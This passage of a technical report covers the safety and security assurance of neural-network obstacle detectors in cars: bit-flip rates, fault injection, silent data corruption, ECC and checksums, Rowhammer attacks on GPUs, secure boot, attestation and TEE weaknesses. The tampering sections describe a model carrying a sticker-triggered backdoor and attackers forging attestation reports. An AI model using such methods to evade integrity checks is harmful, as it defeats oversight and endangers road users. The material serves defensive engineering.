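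These calculations are much harder for a computer that runs neural networks. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), automated vehicles need much more powerful hardware than traditional control units, which makes many of the standard's detailed techniques very burdensome or even impossible to apply.

### Memory errors in the obstacle detector

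The rate of soft errors in the detector's weights is easier to estimate. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists the rates that the chip maker measured for its programmable chips. For one type of on-chip memory, the rate is 15 FIT per million bits in both of the newest generations, down from 692 in an older one. If the detector keeps its 200 million bits of weights in such memory, the rate is

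200 × 15 = 3,000 FIT.

AMD counts alpha particles separately, and including them could raise this rate to about 4,400 FIT. Other types of memory have different rates, so the maker needs figures for the chips it uses.

At 3,000 FIT, one car would have a flip about once every 333,000 hours, or 38 years of continuous driving. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have about 1,200 flips a year. AMD's *Reliability Estimation* warns against confusing the rate for one unit with the rate for everything a company has shipped. ISO 26262's limits apply to the single car. If every flip caused the hazard, the detector would exceed the ASIL B limit by a factor of 30 and the ASIL D limit by a factor of 300.

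Error-correcting memory reduces the rate. Suppose that it handles 99.9 per cent of memory faults, as *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* assumes for a small buffer. The weights then contribute

3,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 3 FIT.

This is below the ASIL D limit, but leaves only 7 FIT for the camera, processor, network and brakes. Protecting the memory cells is also not enough. The buffer's first estimated SPFM was 85.35 per cent, too low even for ASIL B, because about a seventh of the possible faults were in control and decoding circuits that the error correction does not cover.

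### How many flips change the answer

Without error correction, the weights could still meet the ASIL B limit if at most one bit flip in 30 caused a missed obstacle, and the ASIL D limit if at most one in 300 did.

Many bit flips have no effect on the output. A change in a low bit may disappear when the computer rounds the result, and a wrong weight does nothing if its input is zero. Networks also commonly replace negative sums with zero or keep only the largest of several values, so an error in a discarded value vanishes. Finally, a detector compares its score with a threshold, so an error that lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.93 doesn't change the decision if both scores are above the threshold.

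The share of errors that are harmless depends on the number format and on where the error occurs. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the BF16 inputs to matrix multiplications while training a small language model. Only flips in the five highest exponent bits measurably affected the model's performance, and flips in three of those bits led to invalid numbers. In AMD's programmable chips, typically only about one flip in 20 in the configuration memory causes a malfunction, mainly because most of the wiring those bits control is unused. That figure doesn't apply to a network's weights, since nearly all of them take part in the calculation.

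The maker therefore has to measure the share for its own detector by fault injection. Engineers flip a randomly chosen bit, run the detector and check for missed obstacles. By the 3/p rule, 900 flips without a dangerous miss would support the claim that the share is below one in 300. Engineers must test each flip on many pictures, because a flipped weight stays wrong until the computer reloads it, and the detector processes 36,000 pictures an hour.

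The choice of pictures also matters. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) points out that if engineers choose bits and moments uniformly at random, most trials miss dangerous situations. It proposes searching for the most harmful bits and flipping them at critical moments. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it overstates the rate of accidental failures because particles strike at random. To estimate that rate, engineers can choose bits at random, test them in critical scenes, and weight the results by how often those scenes occur.

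Flips also occur in the processor. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, simulated a commercial chip design that speeds up small neural networks. They injected more than two million faults for each of three networks: two image classifiers and a speech recogniser. They assumed that the memory was already protected, and gave the accelerator a share of the chip's 10 FIT in proportion to its area. The smallest version occupies 12 per cent of the chip, so its share is 1.2 FIT. At 0.3 milliseconds per answer, it can give 12 million answers an hour, so the limit is

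1.2 × 10⁻⁹ / (1.2 × 10⁷) = 10⁻¹⁶ wrong answers per run.

All four versions of the accelerator met the requirements for ASIL B and C but not for ASIL D. The parts that manage the flow of data and decode the weights were generally the most sensitive. These parts can be small, but a single error in them can affect many later calculations.

Most simulations flip one bit at a time, which may be too simple. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to inject faults into a GPU's circuits. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors. Some faults produced infinities or invalid numbers, others set values to zero, and the errors often followed regular patterns related to how the GPU groups its threads.

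Particle beam tests include faults that a simulation may leave out. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes exposing a chip running a small network for handwritten digits to a neutron beam. Accuracy stayed near 82 per cent in runs of about 20 minutes. The network kept learning during six four-hour runs, and its accuracy fell sharply in two of them, possibly because of faults outside the memory that the team had simulated. Beam results are hard to apply to other systems. For example, *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) limits its error rates to one board, one network and a fixed set of ten pictures.

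### Silent data corruption in data centres

Hardware faults can also affect the model before it reaches the car. In 2021, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) described a processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, which caused files to go missing. Google's engineers reported the same year that a few cores in every several thousand machines made such errors.

Large training runs use so many processors that these faults become regular events. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite two reports from developers. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs. Six events in that time are equivalent to

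6 / (16,000 × 54 × 24) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour,

or about 290 FIT for each GPU. This counts only the corruption that someone noticed.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 computers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They trained the same language model on each faulty computer and on a healthy one, fixing the order of calculations so that any difference had to come from the hardware. On the worst computer, an average of 2.9 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three computers made no errors in that experiment.

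The training error, or loss, looked the same on all the computers, but the weights on the faulty ones gradually diverged from those on the healthy one. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty computers still produced models about as accurate as the healthy one's, and the answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. However, one faulty computer caused a sudden jump in the loss near the end of a run. The resulting model got every test question wrong, while the healthy computer's model got 90.8 per cent right.

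Faulty computers are too scarce for thousands of experiments, so *LLM-PRISM*, a paper written partly by NVIDIA engineers, simulates them. It derives more than 6,000 error patterns from faults simulated in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, and reports 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models with a permanent or intermittent fault in one of 16 GPUs. The table shows the results for the smaller model in three number formats. A run counted as unchanged if the model's ability to predict text was within 1 per cent of normal.

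| Number format | Unchanged | Worse, but training finished | Training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 had the fewest unchanged runs, but its failures were nearly always obvious. FP16 produced more finished models that were worse than they should have been, which is more dangerous for a developer who doesn't know about the fault. Faults that struck in at most one of every 100 training steps had no visible effect on text prediction, while those that struck in at least one of every 20 did. Some models that predicted text almost normally still did worse on tests of language understanding.

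For the obstacle detector, the main consequence is that a random fault in one training computer becomes a systematic fault in every car. The final safety tests use the weights as they are, so the results will reflect any general loss of accuracy, but they may not reveal damage that affects only rare scenes. The developers also need to run these tests on different hardware from that used for training, because a faulty computer could make errors in the evaluation too.

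### Are neural networks naturally fault-tolerant?

Developers often assume that neural networks naturally tolerate hardware faults. There is some basis for this in training, because later steps can correct the effects of an earlier error, and averaging over many processors dilutes an error from one of them. The results from *LLM-PRISM* and from the 15 faulty computers support the assumption for most runs.

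The assumption is weaker for a model in a car. Its weights are fixed, so no later training step repairs a flipped bit. Larger models aren't necessarily more resilient either. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a study in which larger language models tolerated random flips no better than smaller ones. Whether a system meets its safety limit also depends on the harmful faults, even if they are rare. If 99 per cent of the flips in the detector's weights were harmless, the remaining 1 per cent would still amount to 30 FIT, three times the ASIL D limit for the whole braking function. Natural tolerance may therefore be enough for a less critical function if the maker has measured it, but a highly critical function needs added protection.

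### Protections and their costs

The main protections catch different faults, and their costs range from a few extra operations to a second processor.

| Protection | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flip per word and detects two | Three or more flips in a word, and errors in calculations | Typically 8 extra bits per 64 |
| Lockstep | Nearly all faults in one of two processors | Faults that affect both in the same way | A second processor |
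| Self-tests | Many permanent faults | Soft errors and faults that come and go | Some processing time |
| Limits on internal values | Values far outside the normal range | Wrong values within the range | A comparison per value |
| Checksums on matrix products | Errors in matrix multiplication | Errors in other steps | A small amount of extra arithmetic |

Error-correcting memory is the obvious choice for the weights. It would add about 3 megabytes of check bits to the detector's 25 megabytes. Two independent flips in the same word are extremely unlikely if the computer regularly reads through the memory and corrects it. A single particle can flip several neighbouring cells, though, so chip designers often assign neighbouring cells to different words.

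In dual-core lockstep, two processors run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch reveals an error but not which processor made it, so the system must repeat the calculation or switch to a safe state. Lockstep is well established for small control processors. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) cites a core from Andes Technology that combines lockstep with error correction and received ASIL D certification in 2025. Fully duplicating a neural-network accelerator doubles the chip area. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues found that the Arm accelerator could meet ASIL D with only 38 per cent more area. They duplicated the two most sensitive blocks and used more radiation-resistant storage circuits in two others.

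A carmaker can check each car's software with test pictures whose outputs are known, and the same pictures can serve as a self-test. A self-test at start-up may miss some faults, however, because the chip is usually cool and lightly loaded then. Some of the computers in the study by Ma and colleagues passed their initial checks and began to fail them only after being used in training.

Engineers record the normal range of values in each layer and clip anything outside it. If values in a layer normally stay below 6 and the limit is 8, a bit flip that produces 10³⁸ does no more damage than one that produces 8. The software must check for invalid numbers separately, because a test for "greater than 8" does not catch them. Clipping also does not protect against a flip that reduces a value from 5 to 0, which could erase the evidence for an obstacle.

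Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's work, and checksums can verify it without a second full calculation. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

The check values, 62 and 72, must equal the column sums of the product, AB = [19 22; 43 50], and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a flip changes the 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 and the check fails. A similar check on the rows gives 41 and 93, but the second row now adds up to 101. The error must therefore be in the second row and second column, and subtracting the difference of 8 corrects it. For two n × n matrices, the product takes n³ multiplications and the column check adds only n², or 0.1 per cent if n is 1,000.

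Floating-point rounding makes checksums less reliable because the sums differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty computers and got frequent warnings on only one. They suggest that many errors were smaller than the allowance for rounding, that others occurred outside the matrix multiplications, and that the extra work may have changed the load on the processors enough to make some faults disappear. In BF16, the check raised false alarms on healthy computers. The formula for the allowance requires the number of products in each sum times the rounding unit to be at most 0.01. With 4,096 products, the result is 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in BF16.

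Another option is to repeat only the calculations where errors are most harmful and hardest to notice. Xia and colleagues found that in language models these calculations determine how strongly each word influences the others. They repeated those calculations, monitored the rest for unusual changes in size, and rescaled the numbers that guide the weight updates so that bit flips would tend to shrink them. Training stayed close to normal and was only 1.65 to 6.76 per cent slower.

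Checksums suit the obstacle detector better than the models in these studies, because its weights and intermediate values are whole numbers. Whole numbers add up exactly, so any mismatch means an error has occurred. If the maker calculates the sums of the weights in advance and stores them separately, the check can also detect a weight that has changed in memory. When a check fails, the computer can process the picture again, which takes 40 milliseconds and normally still meets the 100-millisecond deadline. A soft error in the calculation will be gone the second time. If the mismatch remains, the computer can reload the weights. If that doesn't help, the processor probably has a permanent fault, and the car should hand over to the driver or stop.

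## Deliberate tampering, secure start-up and trusted execution environments

Failure rates for accidental bit flips are based on the assumption that particles strike at random. But an attacker with access to the obstacle detector's computer can choose what to change, and can often change the self-tests too.

### What an attacker on the machine can change

The simplest target is the model file in storage. An attacker who can write to it can install a version that ignores vans with the sticker. They can also replace the stored outputs for the test pictures, which would otherwise reveal the swap.

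Replacing a library can have the same effect without changing the weights. Detectors usually draw several overlapping boxes around each object, and a library routine keeps the best one. If an altered routine also deletes every box in the middle of the lane, the car will not brake for objects there, even though the hash of the model file still matches the signed one.

Drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls devices, give an attacker even more power. A malicious camera driver can keep delivering a picture of an empty road, and a malicious GPU driver can change any value in the GPU's memory.

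An attacker can also change the weights in working memory after the file has passed its checks. Operating systems normally prevent one program from writing to another's memory, but a physical weakness in some memory chips lets an attacker get around this protection.

### Bit flips on demand

Rowhammer is a weakness in which very frequent accesses to one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows until bits flip. Researchers have exploited it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it for the first time on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

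They found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested, and tried four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, which would turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Either one reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 80.3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The other two hit fraction bits and made almost no difference to accuracy.

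These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each of which hit a different weight. All 50 took about half an hour. With one of the two damaging bits, eight attempts were enough to reduce accuracy by more than 99 per cent on average.

For the attack to work, the researchers had to run their own program on the same card as the victim's, with error correction switched off. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. Error correction on the A6000 repairs single flips but takes up 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), error correction is commonly off by default on GPUs with GDDR memory, and cloud customers can turn it off themselves.

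Later attacks caused many more bit flips. The table compares their results on the A6000 without error correction, as listed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Loss of model accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host computer |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host computer |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host computer |
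| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host computer, even with error correction on |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same protected group of bits. GPUThor attacked four sections of memory with error correction switched on. The error correction detected 94 errors that it could not repair. It also treated one triple flip as a single flip and changed the wrong bit, so the program continued with false data.

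Error correction thus turned nearly all the corruption into outages, so the attack still succeeds if the function must keep running. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The team caused about one such error an hour, and estimates that a cloud computer would lose around 5.5 hours of operation a day at that rate.

In August 2026, NVIDIA published new advice, summarised by OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers. It recommends combining error correction with hardware isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. The 94 detected errors could give the attackers control of the host only when isolation was off, but the one silent error gave them control even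 when it was on. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GPUs they tested.

A hospital that runs a diagnostic model on a rented, shared GPU is more exposed to these attacks than a car, which normally runs only its maker's software. The car becomes more exposed if its maker lets passengers install apps that use the same GPU as its detector.

### Secure boot

Secure boot prevents a computer from starting altered software. The chain of checks begins with a small program in the chip's read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. The carmaker also burns the hash of its public key into on-chip fuses that can be set only once.

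When the car starts, this program reads three things from storage: the next program in the chain (the loader), the carmaker's signature on it, and the public key. It hashes the key and compares the result with the value stored in the fuses. If they match, it hashes the loader and uses the key to check the signature on that hash. The loader starts only if this check succeeds. The loader then checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the drivers, libraries, settings and model.

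An attacker who can rewrite all of the car's storage cannot sign a changed file, but could install an old version that has a known flaw and a valid signature. To prevent this, the chip keeps a counter that records the lowest version it will accept and can only go up. The maker also has to extend the chain of checks to the model file, because if the chain ends at the operating system, the car will run any model file it finds.

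Hashing the detector's 25-megabyte file at 500 megabytes a second takes 50 milliseconds. Hashing a language model with 70 billion two-byte weights at the same speed takes 280 seconds, so its developers might use a hash tree to check each part as it loads.

The checks also do not detect changes made after start-up. The detector could keep hashing its weights in the background, but with 1 per cent of one core's time, a full pass takes five seconds. At 60 km/h, the car travels 83 metres in that time.

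### Measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot protects the car but gives nobody outside it evidence of what is running. Measured boot creates a record for that purpose. Each program hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a protected part of the hardware, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The TPM combines the hashes into a running value:

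Rₖ = H(Rₖ₋₁ joined with H(component k)), with R₀ = 0.

Software can add a hash to this value but cannot set it directly or reset it without restarting the computer. Suppose the components are the loader, the operating system, the GPU driver and the model, and an attacker has replaced the driver. The operating system hashes the false driver before starting it, which changes R₃ and therefore R₄. The driver cannot remove its own hash once it is running.

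Measured boot records the false driver but does not stop it on its own. Someone has to read the record and act on it, and remote attestation lets them do this from a distance. The carmaker's server, acting as the verifier, sends the car a new random number. The TPM signs that number and R₄ with an attestation key that never leaves the chip. The car returns the signed report with the chip maker's certificate for the key.

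The verifier first checks that the certificate leads back to the chip maker's root key and that the signature is valid. It then checks that the random number in the report matches the one it sent, which rules out a replayed earlier report. Finally, it compares R₄ with the value for the approved software. Cars usually run many combinations of software versions, so the report often includes a list of the individual hashes. The verifier recalculates R₄ from the list and looks up each hash separately.

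| | Secure boot | Measured boot | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for trust | Read-only program and hash of the carmaker's key | First program and protected register | Chip maker's root key |
| Input to the hash | Each program or file | Each program or file, then the running value | The contents of the report, for signing |
| Signature | Carmaker signs the software before delivery | None | Chip signs the running value and the random number |
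| Comparison | File's hash with the signed hash | None | Running value with the approved value |
| After a mismatch | Software does not start | Software starts, but the record differs | Verifier can withhold data, keys or permission |

A matching value shows which software the car loaded, but the value stays the same if Rowhammer later flips a bit in memory. The verifier must also confirm that it is still connected to the same machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could show the user a genuine report from a sound server and divert the data to another machine. The researchers tested seven ways to tie the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A hospital could therefore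 attest one server and receive diagnoses from another.

### Trusted execution environments

Attestation with measured boot covers the whole operating system, since any part of it might interfere with the model, and this means approving millions of lines of code. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that shields code and data from the other software on the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the area's memory, blocks outside access, and produces an attestation report on what it has loaded there.

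Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program. Two newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the hypervisor that runs it, and so from the cloud company. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Vehicle computers more often have Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal part and a protected part but does not usually encrypt memory.

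A model that runs on a GPU needs protection there too. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode in which the GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU provides its own attestation report. Because this mode assigns each GPU to a single protected virtual machine, it also prevents a GPUHammer attack by another customer.

The slowdown depends mostly on how much data moves. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares language models on protected Intel processors and an H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tests an H100 that switches between several models and has to load each one in encrypted form. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests NVIDIA's newer B200 with TDX.

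| Hardware and task | Loss of throughput in protected mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processors with TDX or SGX | Under 10%, with up to 20% more delay | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| H100, one model at a time | 4–8%, less with large batches | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| H100, models loaded in turn | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| B200, carefully configured | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
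| B200, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that the GPU calculates just as fast in protected mode. The slowdown comes from a fixed delay for each operation that the processor sends to the GPU, and from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. A large batch spreads the fixed delay over many inputs. If the delay totalled 2 milliseconds, a data centre that processes 64 pictures at once would lose 0.03 milliseconds per picture, while the obstacle detector, which processes one at a time, would lose the full 2 milliseconds out of its 100. Throughput is also an average, so the slowest picture could be delayed much more even if throughput falls by only 1 per cent.

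### What the isolation leaves open

A TEE protects the model in whatever state it arrives. If the approved weights contain the sticker backdoor, the TEE preserves the backdoor and still produces a valid attestation report. It also processes false input without correcting it. Encrypting the picture from a tilted camera or the position from a spoofed satellite signal does not remove the error.

Isolation does not guarantee availability either. The hypervisor controls when a protected virtual machine runs and how much processor time it gets, so a malicious operator who cannot read the detector's weights can still pause the detector or delay it long enough to miss its deadline.

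The isolation itself can also have flaws. In 2026, researchers published several software attacks on AMD's protected machines, all of which assume that the attacker already controls the host. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, one generation of server chips. With XCA's *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor can read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL* leaks data from protected machines through the processor's internal memory. Anyone who accepts a report from an affected chip also has to check that the fixes are in place and that nobody extracted the chip's secrets before they were installed.

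### Attacks on the memory connection

Trusted execution environments are much weaker against attackers with physical access. In three attacks published in 2025, researchers placed a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its socket, and also controlled the server's operating system. These attacks contradict a company's description of protected hardware as "tamper-proof against physical access", which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats.

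The board used in the Battering RAM attack cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with colleagues in Birmingham. It gave them access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap, an attack on SGX by Georgia Tech and Purdue University, at between $50 and $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer DDR5 memory that cost under $1,000, using second-hand equipment and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

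TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel server that had all its updates and passed as fully trustworthy. With that key, they could sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. A safety case that relied on such reports to show that the approved model ran on a protected machine could be wrong about both the model and the machine.

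The manufacturers replied that their products are not meant to withstand these attacks. Intel (2025) did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, but noted that a stronger integrity mode on its newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

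A further attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. It uses a board built from $159 of parts, which someone can install in minutes during a single visit. After that, the attack needs only software. It works on protected machines from both Intel and AMD because their encryption keeps data secret but does not show whether the data are current, so an old value still decrypts correctly. On TDX, the team made its own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one, and Intel's stronger integrity mode does not prevent this.

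Cloud users have responded by checking where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of a server sign its processor's unique identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation report, which takes about 5 milliseconds. A match shows that the server belongs to, say, a known data centre with guards and locked racks. The organisation can withdraw its signature when it sells a server or suspects tampering. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors. Both schemes rely on the organisation's staff being trustworthy, because an insider could install one of these boards in a server that passes the check.

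A car stands unguarded in its owner's garage or a repair shop, where someone can work on it for days. The maker has to assume that an attacker can eventually extract the cryptographic keys from one car, and limit what they can do with them. If every car has its own keys, the attacker can forge reports from that car but cannot affect any other. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the danger of shared keys in an attack on Secret, a cryptocurrency network whose computers all held the same master key. Breaking into one computer exposed the whole network's confidential data.

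### When a security check becomes a hazard

Security engineers usually want a system to stop when something looks wrong, but stopping can be more dangerous than the fault if the function must keep running.

Delay is the mildest form of the problem. The worst-case execution time has to include every decryption, every switch into and out of protected mode, and any wait for a busy security chip. If checking a message's authentication code takes 0.1 milliseconds and 20 other messages may be waiting, the detector's message arrives up to 2 milliseconds late, which the schedule can allow for. But an intruder who sends 10,000 forged messages a second occupies the checker completely, and genuine messages may never get through. The receiver must therefore limit how many messages it accepts from each sender.

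False alarms also add up across a fleet. Suppose a million cars each start 1,000 times a year, and a worn memory cell or a brief drop in voltage makes a sound car fail its start-up check once in a million starts. That is 1,000 false failures a year. A car that won't start in a driveway is a nuisance, but if the computer restarts on a motorway after a power glitch and then rejects its own software, the car loses the detector while moving.

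A security check can disable a system and its backup at the same time. Suppose an aircraft has two independent computers for the same function, and both check their software against the same certificate. If the certificate expires, or a wrong clock makes it appear expired, the check can stop both computers from starting. Safety engineers therefore need to include keys, certificates and clocks when they look for shared causes of failure.

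A security patch may be needed before it can be fully tested. Attackers can exploit a flaw in the operating system within hours of its publication. But a patch may change the detector's timing, and the test for late pictures described earlier takes 83 hours of continuous running, before any approval the change might need. In the meantime, the maker must either run software that nobody has fully tested or leave the fleet open to attack.

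### Separate modules, signed updates and degraded modes

Carmakers reduce these conflicts by moving security work to a hardware security module, a small processor inside the vehicle's control chip with its own memory and copy of the keys. It checks signatures and computes authentication codes while the main processor keeps to its schedule. The main processor can request a signature check but cannot read the keys, so an intruder who takes over the braking software cannot copy them.

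The separation also helps with patches. If a flaw is in how the module handles keys, the maker can change the module's software without changing the model or the compiled program. The maker can then run the stored test pictures to confirm that the detector's outputs are still bit-for-bit identical, and repeat only the timing tests. If the flaw is in a network service, the maker may be able to block that service at the car's gateway (the computer that connects its internal network to the outside) while engineers test the full patch.

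A car downloads an update in the background and stores it beside the working version. It checks the signature and switches to the new version only when parked. If that version fails to start, the car returns to the old one. Uptane, an open framework for vehicle updates, uses two servers. One signs the list of genuine software with keys that the maker keeps offline, and the other signs instructions for each car. The car installs only software that both have approved, so an intruder who takes over the second server can at worst send genuine software that the car should not have.

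Aircraft makers use signed software too, but mechanics load it on the ground and then confirm that the part numbers match the aircraft's approved configuration. Interlocks prevent loading in flight. Airliners also keep flight controls on a separate network from passengers' devices, so fewer flaws need an urgent patch.

The Secure Hardware Extension, a specification from German carmakers, lets a chip continue starting up after a failed software check, but with selected cryptographic keys locked. If an obstacle detector's software fails the check, the detector can no longer produce valid authentication codes, so the brake controller ignores its messages. The driver loses automatic braking for obstacles, but the brake pedal still works as before.

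For the detector, the maker could decide on responses like these in advance.

| Failed check | Response when parked | Response when driving |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on an update | Keep the old version and report the failure | None needed, because updates wait until the car is parked |
| Software or model at start-up | Restore a signed backup copy, or leave the detector off | Restart from the backup copy and warn the driver |
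| Weights in memory | Reload them | Reload them once, then hand over to the driver |
| Authentication code on a message | Log the fault and test the connection | Ignore the message, rely on other sensors for a short time, then hand over |

Handing over control works only if a driver is ready to take it. Without such a driver, the car needs a second, simpler system that can at least stop it at the side of the road, and that system must not depend on the same keys as the first.

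Airbus's electronic flight controls have several levels, called laws. In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking too steeply. If enough computers or sensors become unavailable, the system changes to alternate law, which has fewer of these protections, and then to direct law, in which the control surfaces simply follow the pilot's stick. The designers can let the system reject a suspect computer because the aircraft remains controllable without it. They also have to show that an attacker cannot trigger a change of law during a landing, when the pilots have the least time to adapt.

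## What regulators require and how the evidence is assembled

A manufacturer that has checked its data, tested the converted model and protected the computer must still convince a regulator that these steps are enough. Aviation regulators have not finished their rules for learned components, but they have published unusually detailed expectations.

### EASA's objectives for data

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems share the work with one. These levels describe autonomy and are separate from assurance levels A to E. The paper is not binding, but applicants can use its objectives to prepare for certification until formal rules exist. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will reject learned components at assurance level A or B for now.

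The data objectives start from ED-76A, the European version of the navigation-database standard DO-200B. The applicant sets data quality requirements much like those for a navigation database, including protection against corruption in storage or transfer. EASA adds requirements for labelling, for how well the data represent the operational design domain, and for the independence of the test data.

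To check coverage, engineers can divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. With eight operating parameters of five ranges each, the obstacle detector's domain would have 5⁸ = 390,625 boxes, and many would stay empty. EASA therefore expects engineers to evaluate performance for every pair of parameters, here 28 × 25 = 700 combinations. That is feasible, but engineers can miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as dusk, dense traffic and an unlit trailer.

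Applicants must also trace each dataset to its source and show that they can reproduce every operation on it. When the data come from an outside supplier, applicants may treat a later stage as the origin if they explain how the supplier managed the data before that stage. The detector's maker could start its records when the contractor delivered the data, after the contractor had already left out the boxes around the vans with the sticker.

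For safety-related uses, the test data must not share any data point with the training or validation data. This condition alone would allow consecutive video frames to fall on opposite sides of the split, because they are different data points. The maker has to add its own rule, such as splitting the data by place and date.

Independent test data are so important because theory offers little to replace them. EASA asks applicants to state how far the error in service could exceed the error measured in development. A standard bound on this gap is

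gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. Suppose that d equals the detector's 25 million weights, although it is usually larger for deep networks. The maker would then need about three trillion pictures to bring the gap down to one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests calculating a bound from a large separate test set instead.

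The raw data, all three datasets and the tools that process them also come under configuration control. The applicant gives each a version number, controls and records changes, and keeps old versions retrievable.

### The training environment and the target platform

Applicants need to qualify the training software only if they rely on it as evidence. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently checks its output.

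Developers who start from published weights must meet the data and training objectives for their own further training. They must also control the version and documentation of the starting model. For a model used without retraining, the supplier's documentation can meet some objectives, and the applicant must fill any gaps. This requirement would rule out many public models in practice, since few come with a record of their training data.

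Applicants list every difference between the hardware and software used in training and those used to verify the final model, and assess what each could change. They can skip this comparison if they verify all the model's properties on the onboard target platform, which is the simplest option for the obstacle detector. EASA considers its existing hardware guidance adequate for programmable chips but says GPUs need new guidance because their internal interference is very complex and their processing may not be deterministic.

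### EASA's security objectives

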